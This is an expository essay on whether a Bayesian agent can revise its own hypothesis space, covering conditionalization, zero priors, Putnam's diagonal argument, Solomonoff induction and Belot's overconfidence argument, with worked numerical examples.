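# Can a Bayesian agent revise its own hypothesis space? Fixed frames, unmodelled possibilities and checks from the inside

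## What Bayesian updating takes as given

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from evidence. Its user starts with a probability for each of several competing hypotheses and changes those probabilities as observations come in. Statisticians use it to fit models to data, and many philosophers hold that it also describes how a rational person's confidence ought to change. A "Bayesian agent" is an idealized learner, human or artificial, that revises its opinions only in this way.

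A Bayesian agent learns by shifting probability among possibilities it already represents. It is much less clear whether the agent can correct that set of possibilities when it leaves out the truth. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, often under different names, and they start from the same arithmetic.

### One update, with numbers

An engineer reads the pressure in a boiler from a digital gauge. A regulator holds the boiler close to 5 bar. She is weighing two hypotheses about the gauge and, based on its service history, gives a probability of 0.9 to its being accurate and 0.1 to its reading high. These are her prior probabilities, or her prior. She also believes that an accurate gauge shows more than 5.2 bar in about one reading out of ten, and that a gauge that reads high does so in six out of ten. These figures are called likelihoods.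 A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true.

Two hypotheses and two kinds of reading make four combinations, and the engineer's numbers fix a probability for each.

| | More than 5.2 bar | 5.2 bar or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge is accurate | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gauge reads high | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The four combinations are her possibility space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* requires the possibilities to exclude one another and together cover everything that could be the case, so that their probabilities add up to 1. A hypothesis is a claim that holds in some of the possibilities and fails in the others. For example, "The gauge reads high" holds only in the bottom row.

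Now the gauge shows 5.3 bar. The engineer updates by conditionalization, the standard rule for responding to evidence. She first sets to zero the probability of every possibility that the reading rules out, which here means the whole column for 5.2 bar or less. She then divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they sum to 1 again. The remaining cells hold 0.09 and 0.06, which total 0.15, so her posterior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. This single reading has raised the probability of "reads high" from 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

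Bayes' theorem packs both steps into one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with the upright bar meaning "given",

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The right side of the equation contains the likelihood, the prior and, in the denominator, the total probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses on the list (the 0.15 above). The left side is the posterior. Newcomers often mix up P(H | E) and P(E | H), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures. About 57 per cent of the people who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of people that old died that year.

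Working in odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, is often quicker. The engineer starts at 9 to 1 in favour of an accurate gauge. The high reading has probability 0.1 if the gauge is accurate and 0.6 if the gauge reads high, so the ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is 1/6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 9 × 1/6 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, as before. Her posterior then serves as the prior for the next reading. A second high reading would take the odds to 1 to 4 and the probability that the gauge reads high to 80 per cent, provided that the readings are independent given the state of the gauge.

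The engineer has not considered that the gauge has a memory and may be replaying readings it recorded on an ordinary day last month. Neither of her hypotheses covers this possibility. Suppose the next ten readings are all 5.2 bar or less, as they might well be on an ordinary day. Each is 2.25 times as probable if the gauge is accurate as it is if the gauge reads high (0.9 against 0.4), so odds of 9 to 1 that the gauge is accurate rise to about 30,000 to 1. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the gauge is replaying old readings, the pressure in the boiler could be anything.

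### The frame

Updating changed only how the engineer divided her confidence between two rows of a table. It did not change the possibilities, the hypotheses, the likelihoods, the list of what she could observe, or the rule for updating. These five things make up the frame, which is everything an update takes as given. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe much the same frame when they call the Bayesian agent a "methodological fiction" that has a prior over a well-defined hypothesis space and a likelihood function, and learns only by conditioning. They contrast this agent with the working statistician, who chose all of those things and doesn't fully believe in them.

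The listed possibilities affect the result through the denominator. The engineer divided by 0.15 because her two hypotheses between them gave the high reading that much probability. If a third state of affairs could also have produced the reading, the total is wrong, and so is each posterior she computed from it. The usual form of the theorem assumes that the listed hypotheses have a combined probability of 1. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes the international reference documents on measurement, warns in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) that even someone who only takes a reading from an instrument should allow for other factors that influence the result. It advises including in a measurement model every source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty. This advice is sound for sources somebody has thought of. For the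 rest, the JCGM can only appeal to the understanding and diligence of the people involved, and it acknowledges that evaluating uncertainty is not "a purely mathematical" task.

Hypotheses are listed separately from possibilities because an agent can sort the same possibilities in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If an agent divides the range by length into three equal steps and spreads belief evenly over them, a side between 1 and 2 centimetres has probability 1/3. If the agent instead divides it by area into fifteen equal steps, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, and again spreads belief evenly, the same squares fill three of the steps and have probability 1/5. Philosophers still argue about which division, if either, is right. Conditionalization can't settle the argument, because it applies only after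 someone has chosen a division and assigned probabilities to it. The engineer can similarly use one hypothesis, "reads high", or several, such as "reads high by 0.1 bar" and "reads high by 0.3 bar". The finer set would let her learn the size of the error, but she still couldn't learn about the replay.

The likelihoods often seem the least doubtful part of the frame. Experimenters try to design tests whose likelihoods everybody can agree on, so that any remaining dispute is about the priors. An agent that doubts a likelihood can split the hypothesis "reads high" into two versions, one under which readings exceed 5.2 bar six times in ten and another under which they do so four times in ten. But it still takes the likelihood under each version as given.

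How much can hang on this is visible in a textbook case. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, work through a model in which n measurements scatter around an unknown mean in a bell curve, with a variance (the usual measure of spread) that the analyst assumes to be exactly 1. If the prior for the mean is a bell curve too, with variance τ², then the posterior variance is

1 / (1/τ² + n).

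This formula uses the number of measurements but not their values. With a prior variance of 4, ten readings reduce the posterior variance to about 0.1, whether they agree to the second decimal place or spread over 20 bar, which would be almost impossible if the assumed variance were right. Sosa and colleagues say that models are "inevitably approximations of reality", but the posterior variance measures the uncertainty that remains if the approximation is exact.

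The list of what can be observed is an assumption that is easy to overlook. The standard illustration is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to door 2. She has observed that the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, since he won't open her door or show her the car. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and if he chooses at random he opens door 3 half the time. The likelihoods are therefore 1 and 1/2, so door 2 is twice as probable as door 1 and she should switch. If she instead conditionalizes only on the less specific "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 come out at one half each, and switching appears to gain nothing.

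In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern trace the error to a space that contains the positions of the car but leaves out what the host would have done in each case. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), a later treatment of the same puzzle, also attributes the error to conditioning in the wrong space rather than to conditioning itself. The smaller space is adequate exactly when every possibility compatible with a message makes that message equally probable. Messages that never overlap always meet this condition, but the host's messages overlap, because "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3" both include door 1. An agent can't always build the larger space beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the agent may find out only after the message arrives that it needs a larger space and what form that space must take. The engineer's list of observations has only two entries, above 5.2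 bar and not above it, so it has no entry for the same string of decimals recurring every six hours.

The last thing Bayesian updating takes as given is the updating rule itself. In the standard version, probabilities may change only by conditionalization, which assumes that the agent becomes certain of something. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected with the case of a gambler who sees a dark sky and becomes more confident, but not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. He proposed a more general rule, under which evidence can raise a proposition's probability to, say, 0.7. There is debate over which rule is better, but an agent that can only conditionalize can't take part in it by conditionalizing, because doing so can never give it a different rule.

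The prior is missing from the list of five because an update replaces it, but it can still have a lasting effect. If two hypotheses make all the evidence equally probable, their probabilities stay in the same ratio as their priors, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero. Gelman and Shalizi accordingly count the prior as part of the model, just as open to testing as the likelihood.

### Measuring how wrong a model is

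For the likelihoods, at least, there is a standard measure of error. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Imagine an onlooker who knows the true distribution of the data. After each observation she divides the probability it had in truth by the probability it had under the model, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the long-run average of those logarithms, in other words the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over the model. Written out for a true distribution q and a model p, with the sum running over all possible outcomes x,

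D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x) ].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the model matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the model treats it as fair. Then

D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 ≈ 0.020 nats per toss.

Every head counts against the fair-coin model and every tail counts slightly more strongly in its favour, but heads are common enough to win on balance. The margin of 0.020 is small. After 100 tosses the true distribution typically leads by about 2 nats, a likelihood ratio of roughly 7.5, which many people would shrug off. After 1,000 tosses the lead is about 20 nats, and the ratio is over 500 million. (The order of the two distributions matters a little. With a fair coin and a model of 0.6 the figure is 0.0204 instead of 0.0201, so the divergence is not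 a distance in the ordinary sense.)

The onlooker could do this calculation because she knew the figure of 0.6. If an agent has both 0.5 and 0.6 among its hypotheses, its odds will increasingly favour 0.6 as the tosses accumulate. If its only hypothesis is that the coin is fair, that hypothesis will still have probability 1 after the same thousand tosses.

### Three questions about revision

Whether a Bayesian agent can revise its own hypothesis space is three questions with different answers. The first is whether the agent can change its probabilities inside the frame. For the engineer, this means moving between "accurate" and "reads high" as the readings come in, fast enough and far enough when the evidence calls for it. The second is whether she can notice that the frame is wrong before she has any idea what might explain the problem, for instance by seeing the same string of decimals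 recur in the log. The third is whether, once she notices, she can build a better frame that includes the replay and assigns it a likelihood and a probability.

Working statisticians do all of this, in visibly separate steps. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters in which the researchers began with a model that gave income the same effect on voting in every state. They fitted it by Bayesian methods, plotted the fitted curves against the average survey responses, and saw that the curves didn't match them. They then wrote a new model in which the effect of income varied from state to state, and learned from it that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. The idealized agent could have done the fitting for them. But the researchers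 themselves looked at the plot and thought of the new model, and it is an open question how much of that an agent could do with only its own data, concepts and computations.

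## What updating cannot change

A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there for good if the agent learns only by conditionalization. The proof takes two lines. Let H be a hypothesis with P(H) = 0 and let E be any evidence with positive probability. Then

P(H and E) ≤ P(H) = 0, since "H and E" can be true only if H is;

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0.

This holds whatever E is and however well H would have predicted it. The same reasoning, applied to the denial of H, shows that a hypothesis with probability one stays at one. The engineer gave all her probability to "accurate" and "reads high", which both imply that the gauge shows the present pressure. She is therefore certain that it does, and no series of readings can change her mind.

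Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, applies the theorem to the history of physics. Nobody in the nineteenth century had conceived of general relativity. A physicist of the time who divided a total probability of 1 among the theories he knew would have had none left for Einstein's theory when it appeared, and no later observation could have raised its probability above zero.

Jeffrey's rule, the one for evidence that leaves the agent unsure, doesn't help. Suppose a glimpse of the gauge raises the probability of E to some value q short of certainty. The new probability of H is then a weighted average,

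P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E).

If P(H) = 0, both conditional probabilities on the right are zero by the proof above, and so is their average.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that nobody should give probability 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He advised leaving a little probability, even just one in a million, for the moon's being made of green cheese, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would leave you unmoved. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". One in a million is enough. If the samples are a billion times as probable if the moon is made of cheese as if it isn't, the odds rise to about a thousand to one in favour of cheese.

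Philosophers call a prior "regular" if it gives every possibility a positive probability. An agent can easily have a regular prior over a finite list, or over an infinite numbered list, by assigning 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. No prior can be regular over a set too large to be put in a numbered list. Of any set of mutually exclusive possibilities, at most n can have probability 1/n or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so all the possibilities with positive probability fit in a single numbered list, starting with those at 1/2 or more, then any others at 1/3 or more, and so on. Mathematicians call a set uncountable if it is too large for such a list, and the set of all infinite sequences of coin tosses is one example. Any prior over an uncountable set therefore gives probability zero to all but a countable part of it. If the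 coin is fair, every infinite sequence has probability zero, because the probability of its first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. Yet one of those sequences has to occur.

Many of these zeros are harmless. An agent learning a coin's bias can give probability zero to each exact value, including the true one, and still converge on the truth, provided that every interval around the true value has positive probability. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews David Freedman's results on when this works. For a process with finitely many possible outcomes, such as a coin toss or a die roll, positive probability around the truth is both necessary and sufficient. For a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, it isn't sufficient. Freedman constructed priors that give positive probability to the region around the true chances but still lead the agent, on ordinary data,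 to converge on different chances.

Two repairs to regularity change the mathematics instead. The first allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. The logician Abraham Robinson gave such numbers a rigorous basis in the twentieth century. They let an agent distinguish the improbable from the impossible even in an uncountable set, but they help much less with learning. If H has infinitesimal probability ε and the engineer sees a reading with probability 0.15, the posterior of H is at most ε/0.15, which is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that itself had infinitesimal probability could raise the probability of H to an ordinary value.

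The second repair, due to Karl Popper, takes conditional probability as basic rather than computing it as a ratio. A Popper function can supply a value for P(H | E) even if P(E) = 0. Suppose a computer picks a number at random between 0 and 1 and then reports that it is either 1/4 or 3/4. The ratio formula gives 0/0, but a Popper function can give each number probability 1/2, so the probability of "exactly 1/4" rises from zero to 1/2. The two-line proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that E had positive probability. The proof still holds when E does have positive probability, and an engineer who follows Lindley's advice about readings should give every finite record from a gauge positive probability. Both repairs also need the possibility to be in the space already, so neither would have put the replay on her list.

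### A prior over frames

The natural reply is that an agent who doubts its frame should put a prior over frames. The engineer could give probability 0.99 to her original frame and 0.01 to a second one, in which the gauge replays old readings. Suppose she also starts recording the last digit of each reading. She thinks that if the gauge is live, four successive last digits will match those from six hours earlier about once in 10,000 times, and that if it is replaying a six-hour recording, they will always match. If she checks and they match, the odds on the replay go from 99 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favour.

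The move worked, and it's worth seeing why. Write P₁ and P₂ for the probabilities inside the two frames, and w₁ and w₂ for their weights. Before she looks at the digits, her probability for anything at all is

P(A) = w₁ P₁(A) + w₂ P₂(A).

This mixture of frames is one ordinary probability function over one larger space. Multiplying out the weights gives 0.891 for "accurate", 0.099 for "reads high" and 0.01 for "replaying", which is her old table with a third row. Learning which frame is right is conditionalization on that table. The zero theorem therefore applies unchanged, and whatever has probability zero in every frame with a positive weight has probability zero in the mixture. Neither frame includes the possibility that somebody has wired the gauge to the boiler next door, so the mixture doesn't either. A prior over priors over frames also multiplies out into a single table, as does every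 further level.

The best case for the move is that, even granting all this, a layered prior can learn a great deal. In a stock example, which goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a learner draws marbles from bags. On one high-level theory, each bag contains a single colour, black or white with equal probability. On the rival theory, each marble is black or white with equal probability, independently of the others. The learner starts with only 1 per cent on the single-colour theory, then draws four marbles from each of five bags and finds that the four from each bag match. Each bag's result had probability 1/2 on the single-colour theory and 1/16 on the rival, a likelihood ratio of 8. Five bags give 8⁵, or 32,768, which raises the odds to about 330 to 1 in favour of single colours. The learner now has new expectations even about a bag it has never touched, so after drawing one black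 marble from a sixth bag, it gives the next one a probability above 99.8 per cent of being black.

In *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, Leah Henderson and colleagues (2010) argued that science often works this way. High-level theories, which resemble what Thomas Kuhn called paradigms, determine which specific hypotheses scientists take seriously, and evidence about those hypotheses can in time overturn the high-level theory. They also thought that this layered picture eases the problem of new theories. A high-level theory can generate specific hypotheses and assign each a prior, so a hypothesis that no scientist has yet formulated may already have positive probability.

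This answers a good deal of the worry. Much of what looks like a fixed frame in one inquiry can be a hypothesis in a larger one, and the voting researchers whom Gelman and Shalizi describe could have begun with a model that let the effect of income vary between states. But the recipes have to be written in some language, and the agent can't learn anything the language can't express. The obvious next step is to make the language as wide as possible, by admitting every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program.

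### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no mechanical learner can cover even the sequences that computers can produce. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Consider any predictor that reads a string of zeros and ones and states, as a fraction, the probability that the next digit will be 1. It may be Bayesian or not, and the only requirement is that a computer can calculate its answers. Now write a sequence to defeat it:

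1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first digit is 1.
2. If the answer is 1/2 or more, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Give the predictor the string so far, ask about the next digit, and apply the same rule.
4. Continue for ever.

Every computable predictor fails permanently on some computable binary sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, writing down the digit the predictor rates less likely. The predictor therefore never gives a probability above 1/2 to the digit that comes next.

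Laplace's rule of succession shows how simple the sequence can be. After k ones in n digits, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next digit is 1.

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit | Probability the rule gave that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

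The construction yields a strictly alternating sequence, a pattern that is easy to spot within a dozen digits. One can patch the rule by adding "the digits alternate, starting with 0" as a hypothesis with probability 1/2. But the patched predictor is also computable, and it fails on the sequence that starts 1, 0 and then continues 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Each further patch likewise produces a predictor that fails on some other sequence.

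The failures are also cases of zero priors. A computable Bayesian agent gives each digit of its diagonal sequence a probability of at most 1/2 given the earlier digits, so it gives the first n digits at most 1/2ⁿ and the whole sequence probability zero. Any computable prior therefore rules out some computable hypothesis.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives every computable sequence a positive probability. It covers all programs for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and gives a program of L binary digits a weight of 1/2ᴸ. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. If a program of length L produces the sequence, a predictor using this prior can give the actual next digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most L times. Each time it does, the probability of the string so far at least halves, and that probability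 never falls below 1/2ᴸ.

Putnam's construction fails to produce a computable counterexample here because Solomonoff's prior is not computable. Calculating it exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print a given string, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that rise towards the true values, but we can't tell how far below them the estimates still are. Applied to Solomonoff's predictor, the four steps still define a sequence that defeats it, but that sequence isn't computable, so the prior's guarantee doesn't cover it.

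*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves in the long run as Solomonoff's prior does. This already seems to follow from Putnam's argument, because any computable approximation is itself a computable predictor. The paper adds that the prior's weights depend on the choice of universal computer, and finds no principled way to choose one. Changing the computer alters each weight by at most a constant factor, which can be enormous, but enough data will remove its effect on prediction. The problem is more serious for an agent that acts. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior of this sort to choose actions, and proved that a badly chosen prior, such as the "dogmatic prior", can make it misbehave drastically. Leike also showed that no finite computation can approximate AIXI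 itself, though agents that come within any chosen margin of the best policy are approximable in the limit.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats all this as a conflict between two demands on a universal predictor, that it cover everything computable and that it be computable itself, and concludes that no prior is universal. A prior expresses assumptions about what the world may be like. Nobody can justify those assumptions without relying on others, but they can be stated exactly. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) offers one way to state them, identifying a computable prior's assumptions with the set of infinite sequences that count as random under that prior, meaning those that pass every computable test of its statistical laws. Logicians are still working out what computable inductive logics cannot do, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's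 Program* (2026).

### What the agent expects of itself

An agent with a prior also has opinions about what it will come to believe. The engineer, back with her two original hypotheses, gives a high reading probability 0.15, and such a reading would raise "reads high" from 0.1 to 0.4. An ordinary reading has probability 0.85 and would lower it to 0.04/0.85, about 0.047. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each reading is, is

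0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.047 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10,

which is where she stands today. This is no accident. For any set of exclusive observations E₁, E₂, … that covers every case,

P(H) = P(E₁) P(H | E₁) + P(E₂) P(H | E₂) + …,

because each term on the right equals P(H and Eᵢ), and those add up to P(H). Today's probability is always the expected posterior. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, compares the series of posteriors to a gambler's funds in a run of fair bets. Probability theorists call such a series a martingale.

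The engineer can thus expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction. If she thought the next hundred readings would on balance favour a fault, she should already have raised her probability of a fault. The identity also gives a second proof of the zero theorem, since a weighted average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if every number with a positive weight is zero.

The weights in the average are her own probabilities for the readings, so someone with different probabilities can get a different result. An onlooker who knows that the gauge is replaying an ordinary day, on which one reading in ten was high, would calculate her expected posterior as 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.047, or about 0.082. He would therefore expect her suspicion of the gauge to fall. She can't make the same forecast about herself, because it depends on a hypothesis she doesn't have.

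Over an infinite run of data, the identity leads to a much stronger result. Paul Lévy proved a version of it in 1937, and Joseph Doob later generalized it. Suppose the complete infinite sequence of observations would settle a claim. Before seeing any of them, an agent with an ordinary prior is certain that its probability for the claim will tend to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. A gambling argument gives part of the reason. If the probability kept swinging from below 1/4 to above 3/4, someone could profit without limit by buying bets on the claim at every low and selling them at every high. Fair bets with bounded stakes can't offer unlimited expected profit, so endless swings must have probability zero. The probability therefore converges, and because the complete data settle the claim, its limit is the correct value, 1 or 0.

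Bayesians such as Leonard Savage relied on theorems of this family to answer the charge that their method rests on arbitrary starting points. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* recounts an old complaint against that use of them, which the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman both made. The theorems establish what Bayesian agents believe will happen to their opinions, which is different from what will happen. "Certain" here means that the agent's own prior gives the event probability one. Belot mentions an agent that starts out sure that a coin lands heads one time in three. That agent, too, is certain of converging to the truth, and if the coin is fair it is wrong. (Where an agent's posterior goes when the truth lies outside its hypothesis space is a question with mathematics of its own.)

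### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Belot thinks the usual complaint is too mild. His charge of "orgulity", an old word for pride, is that Bayesianism forces a kind of arrogance even on an agent with no obvious bias. In his argument, an agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to say whether the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block for ever. No finite amount of data can settle this.

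1. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian agent is certain that its probability for "periodic" will converge to the truth.
2. Whatever its prior, there are infinitely many sequences on which it will fail, and some of them remain possible after any finite run of data.
3. If the agent keeps an open mind about the question, the sequences on which it fails are the typical ones.
4. A reasonable person who knew this might well leave some probability for failing.

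Bayesianism therefore forbids a reasonable attitude, and so has something wrong with it as an account of rationality.

The convergence theorem supplies the first premise. For the second, the agent succeeds if from some point on it gives "periodic" at least 1/2 when the sequence is periodic, and less than 1/2 when it isn't. If some finite string fixes the agent's answer whatever follows, that answer is wrong for some continuations, because every string has both periodic and non-periodic ones. If no string does, every string can be extended so that the agent changes its answer, and repeating this forever gives a sequence on which it never settles. For example, suppose the agent's prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a list of all the periodic sequences, with 9/10 of that half on the first, 9/100 on the second, and so on. Someone shows it 0101… until it favours "periodic",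 then chooses each digit to contradict the most probable periodic sequence that still fits the data. Each such digit cuts the weight of the periodic half at least ninefold but only halves the weight of the coin half, so the agent soon favours "not periodic". Repeating the whole string so far eventually makes it favour "periodic" again. Alternating these two steps forever produces a sequence on which the agent keeps changing its answer. This is Putnam's trick again, applied to a question about the sequence as a whole.

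"Typical", in the third premise, is a term from topology that can be defined with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add finite blocks of digits, of any length, and the second player wants the sequence to land in a certain set. If she has a strategy that succeeds whatever the first player does, the set is "residual", which is the topological notion of large, and its complement is "meagre". Against an open-minded agent, she can succeed by adding, on each turn, digits that raise the agent's probability above 1/2 and then digits that lower it below 1/2. So the sequences that defeat the agent form a residual set, to which the agent gives probability zero.

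Belot grants that every method of answering the question, Bayesian or not, has the same weakness. His complaint is that the Bayesian is also certain of success. He rejects two ways out. A Bayesian can't dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream, because observation would eventually rule out every false hypothesis about which sequence this is. Banning open-minded priors for such problems is no better, since somebody who tracks a moon's tumbling and wonders whether the motion is chaotic or has some very long period seems quite right to keep the question open. A related problem also affects all priors, open-minded or not. Every Bayesian who forecasts the probability of snow each day is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, yet for every such forecaster the typical sequences of weather are ones in which the forecasts are badly off.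 In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot later argued that prominent non-Bayesian accounts of rationality also run into trouble with problems that nobody can be sure of solving.

The replies divide over which premise to attack, and partly over what the argument says. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, read it as a ban on giving probability 1 to a meagre set. Both this ban and a stricter rule, under which every meagre set must have probability zero, are self-defeating as standards of modesty. The ban would rule out the ordinary model of a fair coin, in which the proportion of heads tends to one half with probability 1, because the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set. The stricter rule would be odder still, because it would make the agent certain that the proportion of heads will swing for ever between values near 0 and values near 1, and no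 data could shake that certainty.

Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this criticism attacks a claim the argument doesn't make. The argument requires only that doubt about one's success is sometimes permissible, not that it's compulsory. They compare it with a lottery that the probabilist Bruno de Finetti imagined, with one ticket for every whole number. It seems permissible to think such a lottery fair, but an axiom called countable additivity rules this out. Under the axiom, the probability of an infinite numbered list of exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. The tickets' probabilities should therefore add up to one, but the total is infinite if each ticket has the same positive probability and zero if each has zero. De Finetti required additivity only for finite lists, so an agent who follows him can give each ticket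 probability zero and the whole lottery probability one.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers Belot by dropping the same axiom. In the paper's example, one coin behaves over every finite stretch as if it landed heads nine times in ten, but its long-run frequency of heads is one in ten. A second coin has these figures reversed. The agent gives each coin probability one half. On seeing mostly heads, it concludes that it has the first coin and that the long-run frequency is one in ten. But if the long-run frequency is one in ten, the agent will eventually see mostly tails and favour the second coin, with its long-run frequency of nine in ten. It ends up confident of the wrong answer and, on Elga's analysis, knows beforehand that it will.

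Cisewski and colleagues dispute that analysis. They model each coin as one whose bias changes at some unknown toss. The agent is sure that the change will come, and equally sure, at every finite stage, that it hasn't come yet. So it never expects to be looking at misleading data, and by its own lights it keeps getting the answer right. They accept that other priors of this kind do remove the guarantee. If both coins look fair over every finite stretch and differ only in the long run, the agent's probability for each stays at 1/2 whatever it sees. They doubt that an agent who knows in advance that no data will teach it anything is a good model of modesty. That seems a fair criticism of the example, but it is less damaging to the general strategy. Nielsen and Stewart prove that for any ordinary prior there is another, without countable additivity, that agrees with it about every finite set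 of observations and gives probability 1 to every residual set. An agent with such a prior can predict tosses exactly as the fair-coin model does and still expect to fail wherever failure is typical. How countable additivity bears on convergence is still debated, recently in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026).

Huttegger prefers to keep the axiom and question the infinite sequences. Nobody observes one, and in the theory they stand in for very long finite records. Huttegger also points out that no agent can be open-minded about everything, because by the counting argument some sequences must have probability zero from the start. A closed mind isn't always a fault, either. Someone who thinks that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and who has seen one head and one tail, can reasonably be certain that the tosses won't all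 come out the same from some point on. Huttegger adds that topology is a theory of closeness, and that there is no general reason why degrees of belief should follow it. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with this last point. They say that Belot's argument still lacks an account of when confidence ought to track what is topologically typical, and that the fourth premise is hard to assess without one.

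Huttegger returned to the problem in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), using infinitesimals and their reciprocals, which are larger than any ordinary whole number. Suppose the number of coin tosses is infinitely large in this sense. The agent's probability that the last toss lands heads stays at one half after any ordinary finite number of tosses, and the agent expects that evidence it could gather will never bring it closer to the truth. But it can expect to get as close as it likes to the truth about whether half of all tosses land heads. The standard theorem treats the two claims alike, whereas with infinitesimals an agent can be modest about the first and confident about the second. Whether it has these attitudes depends on its prior, so its modesty still reflects only what it already thinks about its evidence.

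Another response makes convergence a requirement. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a "convergentist" Bayesianism that judges a prior partly by where its posteriors will end up. Cisewski and colleagues replace topology with a social test, under which opinions are modest if people who disagree can resolve their differences by looking at the same evidence. Their test relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two agents agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their forecasts will become practically identical as shared data accumulate. This is a sensible test of stubbornness, but it depends on the agents agreeing about which events have probability zero. If the engineer gives odds of 9 to 1 that the gauge is accurate, a colleague gives 9 to 1 against, and neither has thought of a replay, then ten ordinary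 readings move her to about 30,000 to 1 for an accurate gauge and him to about 370 to 1. They have resolved their disagreement on shared evidence, but the gauge may still be replaying last month's readings.

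## Priors that evidence can overcome and priors that it cannot

A Bayesian agent may come to believe any possibility that starts with positive probability, but it matters how much evidence that would take. A mild prior disfavours a hypothesis, but the agent can obtain enough evidence to overcome that prior. A frame-sealing prior makes some assumption immune to any evidence the agent will obtain. Which kind of prior an agent has depends surprisingly little on the size of the prior probability.

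### What a mild prior costs

In logarithms, multiplying odds becomes adding. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log odds. If a hypothesis is true, the average gain in its favour is the KL divergence D between the true distribution and the rival. The number of observations needed to bring the odds to even is therefore roughly

n ≈ ln(prior odds against the hypothesis) / D.

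Suppose an agent gives odds of a million to one that the coin is fair, when it actually lands heads with probability 0.6. The logarithm of a million is 13.8 and D is 0.0201 nats per toss, so it takes about 690 tosses on average to bring the odds to even. About 340 more take them to a thousand to one in favour of the truth. Chance can shift these figures by a few hundred tosses either way. Squaring the prior odds, to a trillion to one, doubles the logarithm and so only doubles the number of tosses needed to reach even odds, to about 1,370. Prior odds of 10^300 to one would need only about 34,000 tosses, or two days of continuous tossing at one toss every five seconds.

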